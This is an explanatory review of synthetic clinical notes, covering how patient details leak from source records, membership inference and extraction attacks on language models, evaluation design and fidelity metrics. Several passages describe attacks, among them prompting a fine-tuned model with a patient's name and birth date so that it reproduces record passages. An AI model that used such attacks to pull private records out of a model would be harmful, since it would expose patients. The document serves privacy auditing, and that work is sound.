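# Fidelity and privacy metrics for synthetic text in health research, and whether they show it is safe to share

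## What synthetic clinical text is and how it can expose patients

Synthetic clinical text is text that a computer model writes to imitate clinicians' notes about real patients. It can be a discharge summary, a radiology report, a nursing note or any other free-text document found in a hospital record. Some hospitals and researchers make it to get extra examples of rare diseases for training software. Others want to share it with outside researchers who have no permission to read the real records, and this is the use that puts patients' privacy at stake.

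Most synthetic notes are produced from real patient notes, called source notes, and some information about particular patients can survive into the synthetic version. Developers therefore offer fidelity metrics, which compare a synthetic dataset with real notes, and privacy metrics, which measure traces of real patients in it. To judge these metrics, readers first need to know how patient information gets into a synthetic note.

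### Why hospitals rarely share real notes

Free text holds much of what researchers want from a medical record, including the reasoning behind a diagnosis and the course of an illness, but it is also the part hospitals find hardest to release. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV-Note*, say the cost and complexity of removing identifiers are often the major barrier, even though studies of public opinion broadly find people willing to share health data for the common good. Hahn (2025), in *Clinical document corpora*, counted 32 collections of real German clinical documents and found that almost none were available outside hospitals, whose administrations usually block distribution even after strict removal of identifiers.

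De-identification means removing or masking details such as names, addresses and dates. The "Safe Harbor" rule in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lists 18 categories of identifier to remove; European law has no comparable list. Software does most of this work, and its accuracy varies from one hospital's notes to the next. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, compared with 97% for dictionary-based tools.

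Removing every listed identifier would still leave the patient's story in the text. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that in children's cancer care, a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together single out a patient. In *DIRI*, Morris (2024) used a language model to match masked notes from Weill Cornell Medicine to patients. The model still re-identified 9% of the patients after the best of three de-identification tools had masked everything it detected.

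Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, give the example of a note with the birth date and postcode blanked out that still mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage, which points to an adult woman in an affluent neighbourhood. They stripped the identifiers from 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital, and trained a model to predict six facts about each patient, including sex, borough and type of insurance. They then searched a patient database for people with matching facts. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model scored 78.35 at predicting the borough from de-identified notes, 82.78 from notes with the identifiers left in, and 58.57 from the diagnosis alone.

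Naming the individual was much harder. The highest success rate was 0.34%, about 37 times the best rate from guessing the most common value of each attribute (0.0091%). The attack assumes that the attacker has the hospital's complete patient database, which few outsiders do. But it picks at random among the matching patients, and a real attacker with some outside knowledge could narrow these down.

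### The MIMIC datasets

Clinical notes are rarely shared. The best-known exception is MIMIC, a family of databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and much of the research into synthetic notes relies on it. The older MIMIC-III covers more than 40,000 patients admitted between 2001 and 2012, according to *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026). MIMIC-IV-Note, the text collection for the newer MIMIC-IV, holds 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports.

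All of these notes are already de-identified. For MIMIC-IV-Note, Johnson and colleagues combined hand-written rules with a neural network and replaced every identifier that either one found with three underscores. In earlier work, the method's sensitivity on radiology reports was 99.9%, and a manual review of discharge summaries found no remaining identifiers. Access still requires credentials, a training course and a signed agreement. The agreement restricts redistributing patients' text, so *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) prints only a shortened excerpt of the real note it uses for comparison.

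This history affects how well results from MIMIC apply to other data. A generator trained on MIMIC has almost no names to leak, so a search of its output for real patients' names will find almost none, even if the generator has retained much of their medical histories. That result does not apply to a hospital that trains a generator on its own identifiable records. MIMIC also comes from one institution, and Hahn describes how documents of the same type differ between hospitals in structure, terminology and local abbreviations.

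### How developers produce synthetic notes

Older systems filled in templates, swapped words for synonyms or relied on people to write notes by hand. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text*, a systematic review by Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues (2025), found that transformers, especially the GPT family, had become the main technique. GPT models are language models that handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. To generate a note, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

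To fine-tune a model, a developer takes one that has already learned general language from a large body of text and trains it further on a smaller collection, in this case the source notes. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that text like the source notes becomes more probable. The developer then samples new notes from the model. In 2020, Julia Ive and colleagues used a related method, training a model on de-identified UK mental-health records. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) treats their work as a foundation for the field.

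A fine-tuned model can carry patient information into synthetic text through its weights. The weights hold general patterns, such as the usual order of a discharge summary, but they can also hold word sequences from individual notes. When a model reproduces these sequences, it is called verbatim memorisation. Repetition makes this more likely, and clinical records are repetitive because clinicians copy text from one visit's note into the next. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 identifiable notes, about a billion tokens. When they prompted it with a patient's name, date of birth and appointment details, it often reproduced passages from that patient's record. They attacked the model directly and did not examine released synthetic notes. If a hospital publishes only synthetic notes, an attacker has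 less to work with because outsiders cannot choose the prompts.

A developer can skip the training, put a few real notes in the prompt (the text a model receives before it starts generating), and ask for more like them. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) did this with examples from MIMIC-III to generate the part of a discharge summary that lists laboratory results on admission. The published prompt omits the examples because they are patient data. This method mainly puts at risk the patients whose notes serve as examples. Ten notes expose at most ten patients, but those patients' details may recur across thousands of outputs.

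In rewriting, a model rephrases one real note to produce one synthetic note, so patient information passes directly between them, and a faithful rewrite preserves the combination of facts that could identify someone. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, a May 2026 study of rephrasing at million-note scale, measured how many facts survive. In one configuration, models kept about 31% of the facts in long notes when they rephrased each note in a single pass, and about 79% when they worked in chunks. Keeping more facts makes the notes more useful for research but also makes patients easier to identify. The models also sometimes made up names and dates that were not in the de-identified originals, so a name in a synthetic note is not necessarily a leak. *Anonpsy* (2026) warns that rewriting can easily alter the logic behind a diagnosis in psychiatric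 notes, where the order of symptoms and life events matters.

Another method reduces each real note to a list of phrases and has a model write a new note around them. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, did this with GPT-3.5 and discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The model receives only the extracted phrases, but a list of diagnoses, drugs and procedures may be unusual enough to identify one person. They found that the synthetic notes were almost as useful as real ones for training software that assigns diagnosis codes, but that notes which matched real data this closely carried similar privacy risks. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) also builds notes from medical terms, but adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output.

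Finally, a developer can generate notes without using any patient records. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) simulates patients and their paths through care, then has a language model write the notes, and offers a public dataset of 70 such patients. There are no source notes to leak, apart from any medical text in the model's original training data. However, the notes are not based on the habits or case mix of a particular hospital. They can still be useful. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* cites a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT wrote labelled examples for training a smaller model to find medical terms. The smaller model reached an F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, of 64.0 out of 100, compared with 23.4 when ChatGPT did the task itself without examples.

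### Four ways a release can expose a patient

Marian Holt, an invented patient, is 58, plays the organ in a cathedral and has HIV. Her hospital removes her name and all dates from her note, which still includes the line "slipped from the organ loft while changing a bulb, fractured left wrist, continues antiretroviral therapy". The hospital uses this note and several thousand others to produce a synthetic collection, which it publishes.

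Verbatim copying occurs when a synthetic note repeats words from a real patient's record, such as "slipped from the organ loft while changing a bulb". The harm depends on how distinctive the words are. A line such as "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath" may also match the patient's record exactly, but it matches thousands of others, so a reader learns nothing about the patient from it.

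Identity disclosure means linking a released record to a named person. A member of the congregation who reads about the fall from the organ loft will know who the patient is. A paraphrase such as "a church musician in her late fifties fell from a gallery" would identify her almost as easily as copied text. The synthetic note may also have merged her accident with another patient's alcohol dependence, which would lead the reader to believe something false about her.

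Attribute disclosure means learning something sensitive about a person from the release. The same reader, who already knew about the fall, now learns from the mention of antiretroviral drugs that Marian has HIV. A list of medications or a paraphrased history is enough to disclose this, even if the wording is entirely new. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore measured the disclosure of diagnoses separately from copied text.

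Membership disclosure reveals only that Marian's record was among the source notes, and an attempt to find this out is called membership inference. If the hospital drew on all its admissions, an attacker learns little more than that she was once a patient there, but if every source note came from an HIV clinic, membership reveals her diagnosis. The attacker usually needs some information to start from. In the attack that Sarkar and colleagues describe, the attacker has somehow obtained the target's clinical note and wants to know whether it was used to train a model on a sensitive subject.

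Publications use privacy terms differently, so a reader comparing reports has to check the definitions. *An ELIXIR scoping review on domain-specific evaluation metrics for synthetic data*, which covers structured health records, uses "identity disclosure" to mean discovering that someone was in the training data. Most privacy researchers would call that membership disclosure.

Some apparent exposures are coincidental. A synthetic note about a 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a broken wrist fits Marian, but it also fits many other women. If the generator would have produced such a note without receiving her record, the resemblance is a phantom match. Investigators can estimate how common phantom matches are with held-out notes, which are real notes from the same population that were withheld from the generator. If synthetic notes resemble the held-out patients as often as they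 resemble the source patients, the resemblance is weak evidence of a leak.

### Fidelity, utility and the language of the tests

Fidelity is how closely the synthetic notes match real ones in form, content and statistics. Utility is how well an analysis or model built on the synthetic notes works on real ones. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* draws the same distinction and notes that earlier work often called both utility. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues describe a fidelity check that counted words beginning with "preg". These words appeared 134 times in the real records of female patients and 44 times in the synthetic ones, and never in the records of male patients, real or synthetic. This suggests that the synthetic records preserved the association between pregnancy and sex, but it does not establish that a model trained on them would recognise a complicated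 pregnancy. Conversely, the review found that incoherent notes could still train software adequately.

Privacy can conflict with both. A generator that reproduced its source notes word for word would score perfectly on fidelity but disclose those notes. BLEU measures how much two texts share the same word sequences. Many of the reviewed studies treated a high BLEU score as a sign of quality, while one treated it as a sign of poor privacy.

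Several of the tests use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives probability P, perplexity is (1/P)^(1/N). If the model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, then P is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues list studies that report perplexity as a privacy measure. Low perplexity on real notes is ambiguous on its own, because a good clinical language model should also have it. A perplexity of 3 on Marian's note becomes suspicious if similar held-out notes average 12.

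An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can use embeddings to find that "fell from a gallery" is close in meaning to "slipped from the organ loft", although the phrases share only the word "from".

In membership inference, an attacker tries to identify which candidate records were among the source notes. These records are called members. The attacker scores each candidate, giving higher scores to records that look more like source notes. Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If the attacker labels every record above 0.5 a member, two of the three members are labelled correctly, a true positive rate of 67%, and one of the three non-members is labelled wrongly, a false positive rate of 33%. Moving the threshold can change both rates.

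The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The six records above form nine member and non-member pairs, and the member scores higher in eight of them, giving an AUC of 0.89. Sarkar and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.79 for an attack on a diagnosis-coding model trained on de-identified MIMIC-III notes. At the threshold they used, the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by 0.47, so removing names had not hidden whose notes the model was trained on. These results do not measure the risk from a published synthetic collection, because the attack targeted a model trained on real notes.

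### What studies usually measure

Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues searched seven databases for work published from 2015 to August 2024 and kept 94 of 1,398 articles on synthetic clinical text. They sorted the evaluations into similarity, structure, utility and privacy. Utility evaluations were the most common, and they considered privacy the main unsolved problem. The simplest privacy check in the review was a search for leftover identifiers, which cannot detect the risk of an attack that uses the rest of the text. In one Dutch study, human reviewers found problems that a name search would get wrong. The synthetic text contained real identities mixed with invented details, and it also copied long sequences involving real medications. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues concluded that automatic metrics cannot fully guarantee privacy and that people with healthcare or privacy expertise should also read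 the output.

*A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data*, by Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues, gives a more exact count of how often researchers check privacy when they work with structured medical data, such as tables of diagnoses and test results. It covers 73 studies published between January 2018 and July 2024 and leaves out free text and images. Of these, 70 (95%) evaluated utility. Privacy was a stated purpose in 67 of the studies, but only 31 of those (46%) evaluated it. Eight of the 73 used differential privacy. Most of the others released or used the synthetic data assuming it was private because it was synthetic.

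Kaabachi and colleagues counted 28 uses of a membership test and nine of an attribute inference test. Most of the studies that evaluated privacy relied on the similarity between synthetic and real records. Kaabachi and colleagues consider this inadequate because attacks can succeed even when the synthetic data look unlike the originals. These figures are for tabular data, so the 46% can't be taken as a rate for clinical notes.

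Reviews that do include text report similar findings, with smaller numbers. Loni, Poursalim and colleagues (2025), in *A review on generative AI models for synthetic medical text, time series*, covered 52 studies, 13 of them on medical text, and faulted two of the 13 for not evaluating privacy leakage. They named the lack of a reliable measure of re-identification risk as the field's major research gap. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, a 2026 article on cardiology, states that no robust and objective method exists for deciding whether a synthetic dataset differs enough from the original to count as anonymous. It recommends testing what an attacker could find out, starting with membership and sensitive attributes.

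## Defining the attacker and setting records aside before generation

A privacy score measures how well one kind of attacker does against one kind of release. The same generator can get a reassuring or alarming score depending on what the hospital publishes, what the attacker knows and which real notes the evaluators use for comparison. Evaluators need to decide these things before the generator runs, because a badly chosen comparison group is hard to fix afterwards.

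### What the hospital releases

A hospital can publish the synthetic notes alone, let outsiders send prompts to the generator, or publish the generator's weights. In *SoK*, a review of membership inference on language models, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) distinguish attacks by the access they need. Some require the weights. Most require the attacker to submit a text and see the probability the model gives each token, and a few use only text the model generates.

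Someone who has only the synthetic notes can search them or compare them with a known record. Someone who can query the model could enter the opening of Marian Holt's note and see whether the model completes it. Attacks on a model usually reveal more than attacks on its output, and researchers have measured the difference using planted records. A model may therefore be unsafe to release even if an attack on the published notes fails.

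*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for organisations that release only text. The auditor works inside the organisation and needs the synthetic text, the source records and some held-out records. The method is the same whether the developer fine-tuned a model or asked one to rewrite the records, though the experiments used non-medical text. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) instead tests attacks on Llemr, a model that answers questions about MIMIC-IV patients. It assumes that the attacker can see token probabilities, so its results are relevant to a hospital that offers this access but provide little evidence about one that publishes only notes.

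### What the attacker already knows

Attackers differ in how much they already know about a patient. A local newspaper reader may know only that a cathedral organist had a fall. A relative may also know the appointment date and the clinic's name, and a former employee may have kept part of the note. Ronaghi and colleagues tested several such levels of knowledge. Most membership tests assume that the attacker has the complete text and doesn't know only whether it was in the training data, so they are a poor guide to what the newspaper reader could discover.

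Nemecek and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs the exact wording. They took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Llemr's training data and 10,000 from its evaluation data, and scored each pair by the probability the model assigned to it. The AUC was 0.5392 with the original wording and 0.5397 with paraphrases written by ChatGPT, so paraphrasing did not weaken the attack, though it was barely better than chance with either wording.

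In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that wording mattered far more. They attacked models trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, using texts from the training data with one token changed at random. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of non-members, one attack flagged fewer than 1% of these altered texts. The two results are compatible because Nemecek and colleagues paraphrased both members and non-members, so a difference between the groups could remain, whereas Duan and colleagues judged altered texts by a threshold set on unaltered ones. So if an attack classified a slightly inaccurate copy of Marian's note as a "non-member", that would not show that the model had retained nothing about her.

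### One patient, many notes

Evaluators also have to choose whether the unit of protection, or what counts as one record, is a note, a patient or a family. For health data, the patient is usually the right choice, because the harm falls on a person and the same patient's notes repeat one another.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured this repetition in 104 million notes about 1.96 million patients at Penn Medicine, a US health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a ten-word sequence that had already appeared in the same patient's record, and found that 50.1% of all words were duplicates. The share rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Of the duplicated text, 45.9% came from another author's note, so separating notes by clinician would still leave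 the same text in more than one group. The method missed paraphrases, so the true figure is probably higher.

Copying text between notes can hide a leak. Suppose 100 patients have ten notes each, and clinicians have copied one distinctive sentence about each patient into all ten of that patient's notes. Suppose also that if the generator receives at least one of a patient's notes, it has a one in five chance of reproducing that patient's sentence.

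First, the evaluators split the collection by note, with five of each patient's notes on each side. The generator receives notes from all 100 patients and reproduces 20 of the sentences. These sentences match 100 of the 500 source notes and 100 of the 500 held-out notes, so both rates are 20% and the AUC is 0.5. The evaluators wrongly conclude that the matches are phantoms, when every one is a leak.

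Next, they split by patient, with 50 patients on each side. The generator reproduces sentences from ten source patients, which match 100 of the 500 source notes and none of the held-out notes. The AUC, counting ties as half, is now 0.6. The generator leaks at the same rate as before, but the test now detects it. Clinicians copy only parts of real notes, so splitting real data by note would probably hide only some of the leakage.

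Testing one note at a time can also underestimate what an attacker learns about a patient with a long record. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks on language models worked only when they combined evidence from multiple documents. The study did not use clinical text, but an attacker could similarly combine weak signals from a patient's 50 notes.

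The same choice determines what differential privacy protects. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) explains that when the guarantee covers single records, people with more records get weaker protection. In a hospital, those would often be the sickest patients. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data, gives the example of a secret repeated in several emails, which a guarantee covering one email at a time does not protect. It recommends protecting whole users, or larger units, whenever possible.

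Some notes concern more than one person. A newborn's record may repeat the mother's history, and the child-protection notes used in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains* (Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) come from cases that involve several people. Evaluators should keep such linked records on the same side of the split.

### Splitting patients at random

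Amin and colleagues treat all of one person's data as a single record and randomly assign each person to the source or held-out group. They then run the generator on the source group alone. Apart from the generator's access to one of them, the two groups differ only by chance. If the synthetic text matches source patients more often than held-out patients, by more than chance would explain, the source data must have caused the excess.

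*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) likens this design to a randomised trial in which inclusion in the training data is the treatment. Unlike in most trials, including one record can change another's score, because all the scores depend on the same model. The paper proves that comparing included with excluded records remains reliable if no single record has much effect on the trained model.

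In one experiment, Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on financial documents containing invented personal details. Its output included 763 identifying details that each belonged to one person in the full dataset. Of these, 492 came from source records and 271 from held-out records, which the model had never received. The two sets of records were about equal in size, so roughly 271 of the 492 source matches would probably have appeared anyway, leaving about 221 as evidence of leakage.

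The held-out group must be large enough to reveal rare coincidental matches. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* used 122,202 MIMIC-IV source notes but compared its synthetic notes with only 204 non-member notes in a preliminary privacy check. If one held-out note in 200 had a coincidental match, a sample of 204 would have about a 36% chance of containing none. The 204 notes were also about 16% shorter on average than the source notes, which could affect similarity measures.

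Developers must also keep held-out notes out of prompts, filters and decisions about when to stop training. If they later retrain the generator on all the patients, its output is a new dataset that the test did not cover, and no held-out patients remain to test it with.

### Base models that may have seen the notes

Most generators start from a base language model that another organisation has already trained, perhaps on text about some of the hospital's patients. Ramesh and colleagues warn that some MIMIC-III notes may have reached base models indirectly, although the dataset's terms prohibit using it to train public models. For a more realistic test, they also used a US county's child-protection notes, which have never been public.

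If the base model was already trained on some of the notes, a random split spreads them evenly between the fine-tuning and held-out groups. Both groups will still produce extra matches, but the difference between them will measure what fine-tuning added. Amin and colleagues point out that a hospital needs to separate this added risk from the chance that the base model would have produced a patient's details anyway, perhaps because the patient's name appeared in its web training data. However, a patient whose details appear in a published note is exposed either way, so evaluators should report the number of matches as well as the difference.

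Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, avoided the problem by using Synthea, a patient simulator, to create 5,000 new records that no base model was likely to have seen. They also ran every test on the base model before fine-tuning, and found that one group of their planted records was already harder to predict. Without this check, that group would have looked better protected than it was. However, the Synthea records were short lists of personal details, problems and drugs, with none of the narrative that makes real notes identifiable.

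### What happens without a random split

Researchers who study commercial language models cannot randomly assign texts to the training set, because the developers have already trained the models. Many have instead treated texts published before a model's training cutoff as members of the training set and later texts as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events in 2023 or later.

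Meeus and colleagues checked such test sets with a classifier that counts words and never uses the model under attack. This kind of method, called a blind baseline, should do no better than guessing. On WikiMIA, it reached an AUC of 0.99, mostly by picking up years such as "2014" and "2023". On a set of book excerpts, it reached 0.94, partly because of formatting changes such as "didn't" becoming "did not". On random splits of the Pile, it scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

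*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found that blind methods, which don't use the model at all, beat the best published attack on all eight test sets examined. On WikiMIA, at a 5% false positive rate, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members, while a blind method using word counts identified 94.7%. The published attacks could have been detecting dates and topics, so their scores were not evidence that the models had memorised anything.

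Duan and colleagues showed the effect by running one attack on one model with two sets of non-members. The AUC was 0.579 when members and non-members came from a random split of Wikipedia articles, and 0.796 when the non-members were articles written from August 2023 onwards. A hospital would make the same mistake if it trained a generator on notes from 2015 to 2019 and held out notes from 2020, because the word "COVID" alone would separate many of the held-out notes from the training notes.

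Removing held-out texts that resemble the source texts can also bias a good split. On average, 41% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out biomedical papers also appeared in its training data. Duan and colleagues kept only the held-out papers with an overlap of 20% or less, and one attack's AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.79. Meeus and colleagues found that their blind classifier scored 0.78 on the filtered papers, so the papers that remained were recognisably unusual. Clinical notes share much stock wording, so discarding the held-out notes with the most overlap would create the same distortion.

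Meeus and colleagues found that, with properly randomised data, no attack on a model trained on the Pile exceeded an AUC of 0.54. This is only weak reassurance for hospitals. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs more computation because it trains many comparison models. It succeeded, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Duan and colleagues also found that attacks improved as a model was trained for more passes over its data. Large models are usually trained on most of their text about once, whereas a hospital may fine-tune a model on a small collection several times.

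### Repairing a flawed comparison

One fix is to compare texts written closer together in time. Meeus and colleagues compared scientific papers from the month before a model's cutoff with papers from the month after, and the blind classifier's AUC fell to 0.53. Das and colleagues still found differences in a similar set, where papers from the later month were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", a model OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a formatting command in the template for a conference with a submission deadline that month.

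Even and colleagues correct the scores statistically. They train a classifier to estimate, from the text alone, the probability p that a record is a member, and then weight each non-member by p/(1 − p). A non-member with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with p = 0.2 gets 0.25. This makes the weighted non-members resemble the members more closely.

To test this, they fine-tuned a small model on half of a set of Biden White House press statement titles. The AUC was above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, and about 0.6 when they were the unused Biden titles. The correction lowered the inflated score to about 0.6. The method fails if some members have no counterparts among the non-members, because weighting cannot supply them. It also depends on the classifier capturing the relevant differences.

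A hospital that generates its own synthetic notes rarely needs such repairs, since it can randomly choose which patients to set aside beforehand. A blind baseline is still an easy way to check the split, although a score near 0.5 cannot rule out subtler differences between the groups. It would also help interpret small effects such as the AUC of 0.54 for Llemr. Nemecek and colleagues used the model's official training and evaluation data and acknowledge the concern about groups defined after training. A slight difference between the two sets of questions could produce a score that low without any memorisation.

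### What an evaluation must state

Readers can interpret a privacy result only if the evaluators report:

- what the hospital will release, and whether the test attacked that or something else
- what the attacker knows about the patient and whether this includes the exact text of a note
- the unit of protection, and how they handled patients with several notes and notes about several people
- how and when they chose the held-out group, and whether they removed any records afterwards
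- the number of patients and notes in each group
- which base model the developer used, whether it could have seen the notes, and how it scored before fine-tuning
- the score of a blind baseline on the same two groups
- the results for source and held-out patients separately, with a measure of statistical uncertainty

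## Measuring how well synthetic notes stand in for real ones

Synthetic notes are worth releasing only if researchers can use them in place of real ones. Different fidelity metrics compare synthetic and real notes on different features, such as length, wording, meaning or the mix of topics. Evaluators can also measure utility by training software on synthetic notes and testing it on real ones. The two approaches often give conflicting results.

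### Comparing lengths and medical terms

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. To apply it to note length, evaluators sort the notes into bins and calculate the share of real notes, P, and of synthetic notes, Q, in each bin i:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

Suppose 20% of the real notes are short, 50% are medium and 30% are long, while the synthetic shares are 10%, 60% and 30%. The divergence is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3), which is 0.139 − 0.091 + 0, or about 0.05 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The divergence is zero when the shares are identical and has no upper limit.

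The result depends on the order of P and Q, and swapping them in this example gives 0.04. If none of the synthetic notes were short, the divergence would be infinite. Software usually prevents this by adding a small amount to empty bins, but the size of that amount can dominate the score. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by measuring how far each distribution is from the average of the two, then averaging the results. In this example it is about 0.01.

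The same formula works for medical terms if the share of each term replaces the share of each bin. Evaluators often also use Jaccard similarity, the number of terms found in both collections divided by the number found in at least one. If the real notes use 100 terms, the synthetic notes use 80, and 60 appear in both, the similarity is 60/120, or 0.5.

Counts of single terms do not record which terms appear together in a note. If a generator moved Marian Holt's antiretroviral drugs into the note of a patient without HIV, every term would be as common as before. Counting pairs of terms within a note can detect this. Neither method distinguishes "fracture" from "no fracture".

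### Comparing wording and fluency

BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording a generated text has in common with a real one, called the reference. BLEU starts from the generated text. For each length n from one to four words, p(n) is the share of its n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and a repeated sequence counts no more often than it occurs there. The score is:

BLEU = B × (p(1) × p(2) × p(3) × p(4))^(1/4)

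B is a penalty for short texts. It equals 1 if the generated text is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the generated text.

ROUGE-N is the share of the reference text's n-word sequences that also appear in the generated text. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Dividing the length of that series by the lengths of the generated text and the reference gives precision and recall, respectively, which ROUGE-L combines into one score.

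Suppose the real note contains "patient denies chest pain". A synthetic note with "patient reports chest pain" reverses the meaning but matches three of the four words and one of the three two-word sequences. A version of BLEU that counts only single words and two-word sequences gives it √(3/4 × 1/3), or 0.5. "No chest pain reported" preserves the meaning but gets only 0.41.

These scores also need a suitable reference. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) generated discharge notes about real patients at a Swiss hospital, so they could use the notes clinicians had already written for the same stays. A synthetic note about an invented patient has no such counterpart, so Sun, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text*, compared each synthetic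 sentence with the whole pool of real sentences. This method gives high scores to stock phrases and the highest possible score to a sentence copied from a patient's record.

Perplexity can be calculated without reference text. Evaluators run a separate language model over the synthetic notes, and a low score means the model found them easy to predict, which suggests fluent text. But repetition is also easy to predict, so a note that said "patient stable" fifty times could score very well. Evaluators should compare the score with that of real notes under the same model. Clinicians' abbreviations and fragments can be hard to predict, so synthetic notes with much lower perplexity than real ones are probably too tidy.

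Readers should check whether a publication treats higher or lower perplexity as better. In *SynthTextEval*, a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025) describe higher perplexity as a sign of greater coherence, although the formula implies the opposite.

### Comparing meaning and variety

BERTScore replaces exact word matches with embeddings. A language model gives each token an embedding that reflects its context, and the software finds the most similar token in the other text. Recall, R, is the average best similarity for the tokens in the real text. Precision, P, is the average for the tokens in the synthetic text. The final score is:

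F = 2PR / (P + R)

If the best similarities are 0.9 and 0.7 for two real tokens, and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for three synthetic tokens, then R is 0.8, P is 0.7 and F is about 0.75.

BERTScore gives credit for paraphrases, but it can miss a serious error such as a wrong dose, which may change only one token among hundreds. Its scores also tend to fall within a narrow range. When Burn and colleagues fine-tuned a model, its BLEU score on simple cases rose more than tenfold, from 0.017 to 0.183, while its BERTScore rose only from 0.686 to 0.754.

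Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole collections. The software represents each note as one embedding and converts the distance d between two notes into a similarity, often exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Then:

MMD² = (average similarity between real notes) + (average similarity between synthetic notes) − 2 × (average similarity between a real and a synthetic note)

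Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 among real notes, 0.8 among synthetic notes, and 0.5 between real and synthetic notes. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is then 0.6 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.4. If the two collections had the same distribution, all three averages would be equal and MMD² would be zero. Here the synthetic notes resemble one another more than the real notes do, which suggests that the generator has lost some of the real notes' variety.

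MMD is insensitive to rare failures. If a generator imitates the real collection perfectly except that 1% of its notes are nonsense, MMD² is only one ten-thousandth of what it would be if every note were nonsense, because it is proportional to the square of that share. All of a generator's notes about a rare disease could therefore be nonsense with almost no effect on the score.

Fréchet distance is a related measure that compares only the averages and covariances of the embeddings. If the averages are μ₁ and μ₂ and the covariance matrices are C₁ and C₂, the distance is |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½), where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In a trial of the *SynthTextEval* toolkit on European court cases, two synthetic collections scored about the same as real text on Fréchet distance but worse on perplexity and MAUVE.

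MAUVE takes the embeddings of both collections and sorts them into groups of similar texts. It calculates the share of real texts, P, and of synthetic texts, Q, in each group, then compares both with a mixture, M = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives one point on a curve:

(exp(−c × D(Q‖M)), exp(−c × D(P‖M)))

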